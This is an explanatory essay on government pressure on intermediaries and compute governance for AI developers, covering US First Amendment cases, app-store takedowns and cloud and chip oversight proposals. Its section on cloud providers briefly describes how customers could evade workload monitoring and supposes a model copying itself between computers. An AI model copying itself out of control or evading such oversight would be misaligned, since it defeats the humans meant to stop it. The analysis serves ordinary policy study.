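DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, offers a chatbot that sends its users' data to China. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, concluded that these transfers broke European privacy law. On May 6, 2025, she asked the company to meet the legal requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp could have fined it but chose not to, according to The Spokesman-Review, apparently because she could not expect to collect from a company in Hangzhou.

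Instead, on June 27 she sent Apple and Google, which run the app stores, a notice under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). This article lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must review the report and decide what to do but does not have to agree with it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questioned whether private companies should have to judge a complicated dispute about data transfers, and warned that an app might become "illegal" in one EU country but remain lawful in another.

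The app was still available in August. Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Removal would have had a limited effect, since Germans could still have opened the chatbot in a browser. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models on their own servers.

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. On January 9, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, wrote to the heads of Apple and Google that the companies "must remove these apps from the app stores until X's policy violations are addressed", according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off* (2026).

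Senators Wyden, Luján and Markey had no power to order Apple or Google to remove X or Grok, and they relied on the stores' own rules, as CyberScoop reported. Neither company announced that it had removed either app. Joe Lieberman had no power to order Amazon to act in 2010 either, but he chaired a Senate committee and, though an independent, sat with the Democrats, who held the White House. Wyden, Luján and Markey were in the Senate minority, and they were asking the companies to act against a product of Musk, who had been one of Trump's most important backers.

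### Why stores comply

To keep an app off most new phones, a government has to persuade only Apple and Google. Android users can install apps from other sources, but iPhone users in most countries can't easily do so. The two companies also have reason to act together, because if only one refuses, it becomes the obvious target for the government's anger. They removed Navalny's app on the same day, and in October 2025 Google acted within hours of Apple.

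Apple and Google have much to lose in countries that make demands of them. China is a vital market for Apple and is where its suppliers assemble most iPhones, so Beijing could hurt the company without mentioning the App Store. In Russia, the police could arrest the companies' employees. The penalties in the TikTok law made the companies similarly vulnerable.

This exposure matters most when the official making the demand controls it. Apple and Google do a great deal of business in Germany, but Kamp could not fine them for rejecting her notice. The European Commission, which oversees the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Apple and Google might have responded differently to a notice backed by the Commission.

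Finally, a store earns little from most individual apps. HKmap.live, Navalny's app and ICEBlock were free, so Apple gave up almost no revenue by removing them. The main harm to Apple was public criticism, which passed. TikTok was more valuable, and law professor Anupam Chander told Allyn that restoring it could help address the financial loss from keeping it out of the stores. Apple and Google still kept it out for 25 days.

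TikTok's hosts returned within a day, and Oracle had a particularly strong financial reason to return. An estimate in Fortune put TikTok at roughly 7 to 12 percent of sales at the Oracle unit that rents out computing power and storage. The hosts were also under more immediate pressure than the app stores, because TikTok couldn't run without them, whereas most of its users already had the app. Comparing the two therefore can't isolate the effect of revenue. It still suggests that hyperscalers, which collect large sums from AI developers and own shares in some of them, would be less willing than an app store to drop a customer on request.

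## When US law treats pressure on an intermediary as coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. Officials may criticise a speaker and urge companies to stop doing business with that speaker, but they may not coerce a company into punishing or silencing someone else. The Supreme Court established this distinction in 1963, in a case about paperback books. An AI developer whose supplier came under informal pressure would probably rely on that case first.

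### Paperbacks and card payments

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission "to encourage morality in youth", which could recommend prosecutions but could not ban books. It sent at least 35 notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor, listing books and magazines that most commission members considered objectionable for readers under 18. The notices usually thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein collected unsold copies from the shops and returned them to the publishers. The listed publications included the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, and the state's attorney general later conceded that several of them were not legally obscene.

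Four publishers sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could ignore. Justice William Brennan replied that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The state had in effect imposed a ban without a trial, a hearing or review by a judge. Brennan added that law enforcement officers could still talk privately with a distributor if they genuinely meant to help it obey a valid law.

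Justice John Harlan, the only dissenter, thought that a distributor or publisher who disagreed with the commission could sue, or ignore the notice and wait for a prosecution. Brennan explained in a footnote that a distributor would probably do neither, because it loses little money by dropping a few titles, while a publisher loses its investment in the book. The Court therefore let the publishers sue even though the commission had never contacted them. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to sue over a threat that officials made only to its cloud provider.

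Half a century later, a federal appeals court applied the rule to a case about pressure on payment companies. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to stop adult advertising on Backpage, a classified-advertising website. On June 29, 2015, he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official letterhead, demanding that they "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads there, the magazine Reason reported. Both companies stopped processing payments for all of the site's ads, including ads that were not for adult services, according to WILMap's *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County*.

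The trial judge refused Backpage an injunction because Sheriff Dart had no legal authority over the card companies, as Techdirt explained. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, reversed that decision on November 30, even though Dart could not have punished Visa or MasterCard himself. Judge Richard Posner wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that an official violates the First Amendment by trying to shut down an "avenue of expression" through actual or threatened government power. The court also rejected Dart's claim that he had merely expressed his personal distaste for the site, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Backpage.

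### The regulator and the insurers

Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. One policy illegally covered intentional crimes. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The NRA alleged that Vullo met executives of the insurer Lloyd's of London two weeks later and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she wrote to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later agreed to drop all NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones, and paid fines totalling $13.3 million.

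An appeals court dismissed the NRA's claims, treating Vullo's conduct as ordinary government speech and law enforcement. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true. It held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of adverse government action. The official must also have acted to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

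Lower courts commonly consider four factors when they separate persuasion from threats:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. Vullo's letters were polite, but she could investigate and fine every company that received one, and Lloyd's did what she asked. The Court also held that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. A promise to approve a cloud provider's merger if the provider dropped an AI developer could therefore count as coercion.

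Vullo argued that she had regulated only business relationships, which are not speech. The Court focused on her purpose rather than the kind of business she had interfered with. This helps AI developers, because renting servers, like selling insurance, is not speech. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not protect Vullo either.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but wanted courts to distinguish censorship from retaliation. She noted in her concurrence, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), that nobody had stopped the NRA from publishing its magazine or holding its annual meeting. She thought the NRA's complaint fit better as a claim of retaliation for past speech. In such cases the plaintiff generally has to show that its speech helped motivate the official's action, but the government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway.

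Before *Vullo*, some courts had found a First Amendment violation only if the threat was strong enough to overwhelm the company's will. Lakier (2026) argued in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that *Vullo* rejected this approach. On this reading, officials may never intentionally use threats or promises to suppress speech, however small the threat and whether or not it works. But the Court did not expressly overrule the earlier decisions, and Lakier warned that lower courts might not recognize how much *Vullo* had changed the law.

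Despite the NRA's victory, the appeals court dismissed its case against Vullo again in 2025, because officials are immune from damages unless they violate a right that was clearly established at the time. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on February 23, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). This immunity does not prevent a court from ordering an official to stop the coercion.

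### Proving who caused the removal

A plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. It must show that the defendant has caused it an injury or soon will, and that a court order would probably help. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they lacked standing.

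Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, said the plaintiffs had to link a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to a later restriction on a particular plaintiff. Most could not, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before most of the contacts at issue. One plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, came closer, but the contacts had largely subsided by the time she sued. An injunction would probably have changed nothing by then, since the platforms remained free to enforce their own rules. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that officials might now get away with coercion if they were subtle enough.

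Officials applied pressure much more openly over apps that track immigration agents. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group that reported sightings of ICE agents around Chicago, and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of the agents. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. Rosado and Kreisau sued Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem in February 2026. The makers of ICEBlock, the app whose removal Bondi had announced, had filed a similar suit in Washington two months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*.

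Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for Rosado and Kreisau on April 17. He cited several statements by Bondi and Noem, which he called "intimations of a threat" to prosecute the companies, according to the Miami Herald. His injunction followed on May 5. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred officials from pressing Facebook or Apple, formally or informally, to suppress the group or the app. It also required them to send the order to the people they had contacted at both companies. Alonso did not order Facebook or Apple to restore anything because neither was a party to the case.

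In June the government asked the court to dismiss the case (MediaPost, *Trump Admin To Judge*, 2026), and in November it settled (AppleInsider, *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app*, 2026). An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review Alonso's reasoning in this case, and other judges need not follow it.

### Why officials go to the intermediary

Seth Kreimer, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the appeal of this strategy in *Censorship by Proxy* (2006). An internet company earns very little from any one user's speech but could bear the full penalty for carrying it, so it tends to remove anything doubtful, including lawful material. A government that cannot easily reach or defeat a speaker can instead pressure whichever company between the speaker and the audience is most likely to give in.

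Jack Balkin of Yale Law School extended the idea in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014). Governments used to fine, jail or sue speakers and publishers, who could defend themselves in court. Balkin argued that governments increasingly regulate speech by threatening the companies that run digital infrastructure or enlisting their cooperation. His examples include the pressure on companies that served WikiLeaks. A speaker may not know that officials were involved, and no judge has to approve the restriction first.

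The NRA says it learned of the pressure on Lockton, which administered its insurance, when Lockton's chairman made a "distraught telephone call" to say that the company was cutting ties to avoid losing its licence in New York. Other companies might stay silent, since they still have to deal with the regulator. Lakier concluded that many cases of even strongly coercive pressure will never reach court.

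Kreimer's account fits a frontier developer less well than an ordinary website user, because a hyperscaler has a financial stake in the developer and so has more reason to resist pressure, or at least to warn its customer. But the hyperscaler also stands to lose far more business with the government than Lockton stood to lose in New York.

### If officials threatened an AI developer's compute

The developer would first have to show that officials were punishing its speech. *Vullo* would fit closely if officials had threatened a cloud provider because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president. The case would be harder if they had made the threat because they disliked a chatbot's political answers, since courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as the developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as speech in an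 early ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death.

If officials acted because they feared that a model could help criminals break into computer systems, they would be regulating what a product can do, and the First Amendment might offer no protection. A dispute can also involve both speech and conduct. A developer that refuses to let the military use its model for certain purposes is setting a condition of sale, but its public explanation of the refusal is speech. Judges had to consider both in the 2026 litigation over the ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic, and *Vullo* was among the cases they cited.

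FinRegRag's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo is out. What might it mean?* asked whether the ruling would help a customer if no constitutional right was at stake, for example if a regulator pressed banks to drop fossil fuel companies. Such pressure has a long history. Lakier recounts that in the early 1960s President Kennedy tried to keep steel prices down by threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. A developer with no constitutional claim would have to argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers or denied it a fair procedure.

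The government's best argument is that it would have acted regardless of what the developer said. If officials learn that a model is dangerous, they need to be able to call its cloud provider, and *Bantam Books* allows them to discuss compliance with a valid law. Justice Jackson also pointed out that enforcing the law often involves coercion. The argument is strong if the supplier may be breaking a law by serving the developer, but much weaker if officials threaten the supplier over something unrelated, as Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's.

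A developer should find it easier to prove causation than the users in *Murthy* did. Its contract with the supplier is large and closely documented, and a sudden cancellation soon after a call from an official would suggest that the call caused it. But a large cloud provider could have business reasons to drop a developer, such as doubts about the developer's ability to pay or a wish to use the chips for its own models. Unless an official talks publicly about the call, the developer may need the supplier's internal records to prove its case, and a judge could dismiss the case before the developer gets them.

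European law could give a developer more evidence of government pressure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to tell customers why they have removed content or suspended service because of illegal content or a breach of terms. Where relevant, they must also say whether they acted on a notice, such as the one Berlin's data protection commissioner sent to Apple and Google about DeepSeek. The United States has no general rule of this kind, so courts there usually have to reconstruct what officials said, and only after the harm has occurred.

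Even a developer that won in court could get relief too late. Backpage took five months to win its appeal. In that time, a cloud provider could rent the chips the developer had been using to someone else, and an injunction against officials would not restore the developer's access.

Courts also give the government more room when it invokes national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in resolving disputes peacefully, largely because it deferred to the judgement of Congress and the executive. It also accepted the government's concern about data in the TikTok case. In both cases Congress had passed a law and the government had defended its reasons openly. When an official privately calls a cloud provider, a judge has no such law or public findings to defer to. Officials with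 a plausible security concern may therefore fare better in court if they issue a formal order.

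## Plans to make computing suppliers oversee AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and US officials have drafted rules that would make cloud providers and chipmakers monitor how customers use their computing power. The stated aims were safety and national security, and most of the rules concerned foreign customers. A 2023 executive order did require American developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of the rules let the government order a cloud provider to cut off an American developer.

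### Why researchers chose compute

Developers build a model from data, algorithms and compute. They can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so a regulator has trouble controlling who has them. Chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that four properties make compute a good point of regulation:

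- It is detectable, because the data centres that train frontier models are large and use a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can keep chips from a customer.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and calculations and check the count.
- Few companies make it. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

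A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, to steer compute towards projects it favours, or to enforce a ban. The more far-reaching enforcement ideas included chips that could be restricted remotely and training runs that could start only if several parties agreed. The paper's nineteen authors, who included researchers from OpenAI and several universities, differed widely on which of these ideas, if any, were desirable.

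They also acknowledged that compute rules would miss some dangers, such as a specialised military model, which may need little computing power. The argument for the rules is strong for frontier models, but a government could use the same control over suppliers for other purposes, such as having them withhold chips from a developer that criticised the president.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

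Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers help AI regulators in roughly the way banks help the authorities that fight money laundering. Banks identify their customers, keep records, look for suspicious transactions and refuse some business. Cloud providers would have four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting a developer's weights, algorithms and training data from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues thought these measures, together with good security practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

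Record keeping requires little new work, since providers must already know who used which machines, and for how long, to bill their customers. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use the records to trace a model to the company that trained it.

Verifying is harder. The provider would confirm who the customer is and check whether the customer's account of its work matches how the machines are running. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One group used data from more than 3,000 workloads on a computing cluster at MIT to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

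The MIT result may not hold in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more. An error rate of 5 percent could also be too high if each false alarm led a regulator to investigate a customer. A customer with something to hide could alter its workload, which would probably slow it down, or divide the work among several providers, much as criminals split a large bank deposit into small ones.

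These checks would not cover training data or safety tests, which the provider cannot see. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually help. This technique uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest.

Enforcement could begin before any violation. A provider might have to withhold the compute needed for a large training run until the customer showed that it had notified the government or obtained a licence. If the provider later found a violation, it could report the customer or restrict the customer's service. If every large cloud provider applied the same rule, a developer could not escape it by changing supplier.

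The scheme works poorly for companies that supply their own compute. Google, for example, would keep the records on its own use. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover this. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped the ties between 25 companies in the AI supply chain, and thought close ties between developers and suppliers could make reporting rules harder to enforce, because less information about their dealings would be public. A regulator might then know more about Anthropic, which rents its compute, than about Google.

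### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Rules of this kind need a way to pick out the largest training runs. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format widely used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each manages 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. The threshold then works out as follows:

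10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 29 days

A developer with 25,000 of these chips would need nearly four months.

A provider that looks only at its bills knows how many chips a customer rented and for how many days, but not how efficiently the customer used them. Even at full speed, 10^26 operations would take about 1.2 million chip-days, so a customer that rented fewer almost certainly stayed below the threshold. A customer that rented 3 million may have crossed it, or may have trained ten smaller models or spent the time serving users. The provider can therefore rule out most customers from its bills alone, but for the few large ones it needs either more technical data or a statement from the customer.

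### The 2023 order and identity checks for cloud customers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training a model above the threshold, how they protected its weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed, had to report its location and size. The order imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, which it used to collect information, not to put government orders ahead of other customers'.

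These provisions would have let the government identify a domestic developer and find its machines. They gave officials no power to delay a training run or to make a supplier stop serving anyone. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

The order also required the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers, which the department proposed in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, a practice banks call "know your customer", and report any foreign customer that trained a highly capable model. Commerce could also have restricted the accounts of particular foreign customers or of customers in particular countries.

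The Commerce Department's proposal would have required little of American developers beyond showing that they were American. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records and checks to domestic customers who rented enough compute to build frontier models, which would have let the government identify them through their suppliers. Commerce did not do so, and it had not finalized even the rule for foreign customers when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which was one legal basis for the proposal, but left in place another, an order on foreign cloud customers that Trump had signed in January 2021.

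### Export rules: from model weights to rented chips

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried a much broader approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. The rule divided the world into three tiers for purchases of advanced chips and, for the first time, placed an export control on the weights of some AI models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private.

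An American developer could have trained such a model at home and sold it to Americans without a licence. But it might have needed a licence to copy the model's weights to a data centre abroad, and BIS could have slowed its foreign expansion by delaying the licensing decision. The rule also offered large data-centre operators a single authorisation to build around the world, and a cloud provider that held one would have risked losing it by displeasing the government.

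Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The bureau objected, among other things, that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the research company Kharon. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

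BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026. In the same document, the bureau acted against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

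The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

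This rule makes a data centre's supply of chips depend on who its customers are, and a government would use the same condition to press a cloud provider to drop a developer. But the rule applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so an American developer that rents machines in the United States falls outside it. Such a developer could be affected only if it also rented abroad from a provider that had large Chinese customers and had to wait for a licence.

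The rule does give BIS some information about American companies' foreign data centres. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sale.

### Bills on chip location and remote access

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several, including periodic inspections and a signal that reveals a chip's location. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a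 record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

Rehman, who claims no legal training, objected that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled inspection, and that stronger mechanisms might not be required for about four years. In November 2026, negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It has good reason to be careful in public because it also has commercial deals with the government over its sales to China.

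The bill would not help the government find, slow or cut off a developer whose chips are in the United States. A location signal also does not let anyone turn a chip off. But Nvidia might find it simpler to put the same feature in every chip than to make a separate version for export. A later Congress could then extend the requirement to domestic chips without waiting for new hardware.

Two other bills deal with rented computing power. The Remote Access Security Act of 2025 would write into law the Commerce Department's power to control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

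Both target foreign adversaries, chiefly China. The Cloud Security Act could affect a domestic developer if its final wording let a provider report any customer, because that developer might be the provider's competitor. The Act would not itself slow or stop the developer's work, but officials could use other powers to act on the report. Amazon's warning about Anthropic that same month had shown that a supplier can prompt government action without such a law.

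### Could a government use these tools against a firm it dislikes?

Supporters of compute oversight point out that regulators mostly know only what developers choose to tell them. Heim and colleagues noted that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. A cloud provider's records would give regulators a second source of information. Regulators could leave nearly all cloud customers alone, because few rent enough chips to train a frontier model. In an emergency, such as a model copying itself between computers, the provider could shut off the machines even if the developer could not or would not.

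But officials could use the same records and controls against a company for political reasons. Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the main risks of their own proposals. A register of everyone able to train a frontier model would also list the companies that officials might most want to influence. If each large training run needed a licence, an official could delay the licence over an unrelated dispute. To protect their own licences, cloud providers might do more than the law required, as some companies did under the sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

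Sastry and colleagues proposed five safeguards:

- leave small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI out of the rules
- develop technology that protects customers' privacy
- use compute controls only for risks that justify action in advance
- review regularly which technology the controls cover
- attach substantive and procedural protections to every control

Exempting small users does not protect frontier developers, which are the most likely political targets. Privacy technology would limit what officials learned about a developer but not their power to stop its work. Restricting the controls to defined risks would protect developers more, because a developer could then argue in court that an order was unrelated to those risks.

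The procedural protections probably matter most. They would have to apply before a cutoff, because a court victory months later, like Backpage's, might come too late to recover the chips. A law could require officials to give written reasons and get a judge's approval before a provider acted, with an exception for emergencies. The idea of requiring several parties to approve a dangerous training run could also apply to stopping one, so that no single official could do it alone.

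Supporters could reply that officials already press suppliers informally, and that a law would at least define when they may do so. That is a good argument if the law also stops the informal pressure. Otherwise officials could continue it, and would also have a register of developers to press suppliers about. The United States never put a full scheme of this kind into practice, so there is no record of its use or abuse. When the government confronted Anthropic in 2026, it used procurement and export law.

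### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included figures that cast doubt on the 10^26 threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. These models, some of which had advanced the frontier, would fall outside a rule that covered only models above 10^26. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, uses the same number to define a frontier model.

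According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through feedback on its answers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, the threshold would still cover the models that regulators worry about most, at least for now.

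A fixed computing threshold will catch fewer capable models as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

Regulators could lower the threshold. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But spending on compute is growing, so a low fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. It also finds that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture a steadier 14 to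 16 models a year. Either kind of threshold could still miss a frontier model trained with far less compute than the largest run.

Kaplan's article discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan saw drawbacks, including that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The measure would also leave suppliers with little to do, since a cloud provider can't calculate a model's loss from its electricity use or its bill. Regulators would have to rely on the developer or on inspectors inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes something similar for compute. The company would publish how it divides its computing power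 among different kinds of work, and outside evaluators with access to its systems would monitor the figures.

Smaller training runs make it harder for a government to identify a frontier developer from its cloud bills, but the developer still needs its suppliers for the experiments before a training run and for serving users.

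## Governments and chipmakers, 2022 to 2026

No American law expressly lets the government order Nvidia to stop selling to a particular American AI developer. Officials might get much the same result by using the Defense Production Act to put other customers first, or by pressing Nvidia informally. They already have strong leverage over Nvidia because it needs their permission to sell its best chips in much of the world. Since 2025, the US government has also arranged to take a share of the revenue from some of Nvidia's sales to China and has become a large shareholder in Intel.

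### Licence letters to Nvidia

BIS, the US export-control bureau, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. In August 2022 it required Nvidia to get a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose $400 million in sales that quarter. Another notice, in July 2023, covered certain customers and other regions, including parts of the Middle East.

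Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits for China. In April 2025 the government told the company by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, although it met the published rules. This made the chip almost unsellable, and Nvidia (2026) recorded in its August 2026 quarterly filing that the change had cost it $4.5 billion in unusable stock and purchase commitments.

BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. Nvidia noted that the government had already used such conditions to limit foreign firms' ability to rent out large clusters of Nvidia chips. The company warned that later conditions might require mechanisms that slow or disable a chip used in an unauthorised way or place.

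US export controls do not cover chips delivered inside the United States, but they can affect an American developer's plans abroad. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to use a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where Nvidia's advanced chips need an export licence. Officials could delay Nvidia's application without deciding anything about OpenAI.

### The government's share of Chinese sales

In August 2025 the government began granting licences for the H20. In return, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. The legal basis was weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. In November, Nvidia told investors that no regulation had put the 15 percent share into effect.

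Nvidia had little H20 revenue to share because Beijing restricted purchases of the chip. By then Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under the licences, according to a summary of its filing by Game Industry Library (2025), and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million.

The government's next arrangement, which covered the more powerful H200, had a firmer legal basis. Licences granted from February 2026 require each chip to enter the United States for inspection before it goes to China, and it incurs a 25 percent import tariff on entry. Beijing restricted these purchases too. Nvidia's H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, so the tariff probably raised no more than about $220 million that quarter.

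These sums are tiny for both sides. The arrangements matter more as a precedent, because the president traded permission to export for something no statute required Nvidia to give. In the same negotiation, an official could ask for a favour concerning a domestic customer. If the aim were to punish that customer's speech, *Vullo* would apply.

Congress may soon limit the chip export licences that the president can offer Nvidia in a bargain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China, and the company reinstated him eleven days later. The affair revived several bills on chip exports, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of them to the annual defence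 bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

### The stake in Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his ties to Chinese companies. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government nearly 10 percent of its shares for $8.9 billion, and Tan kept his job. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

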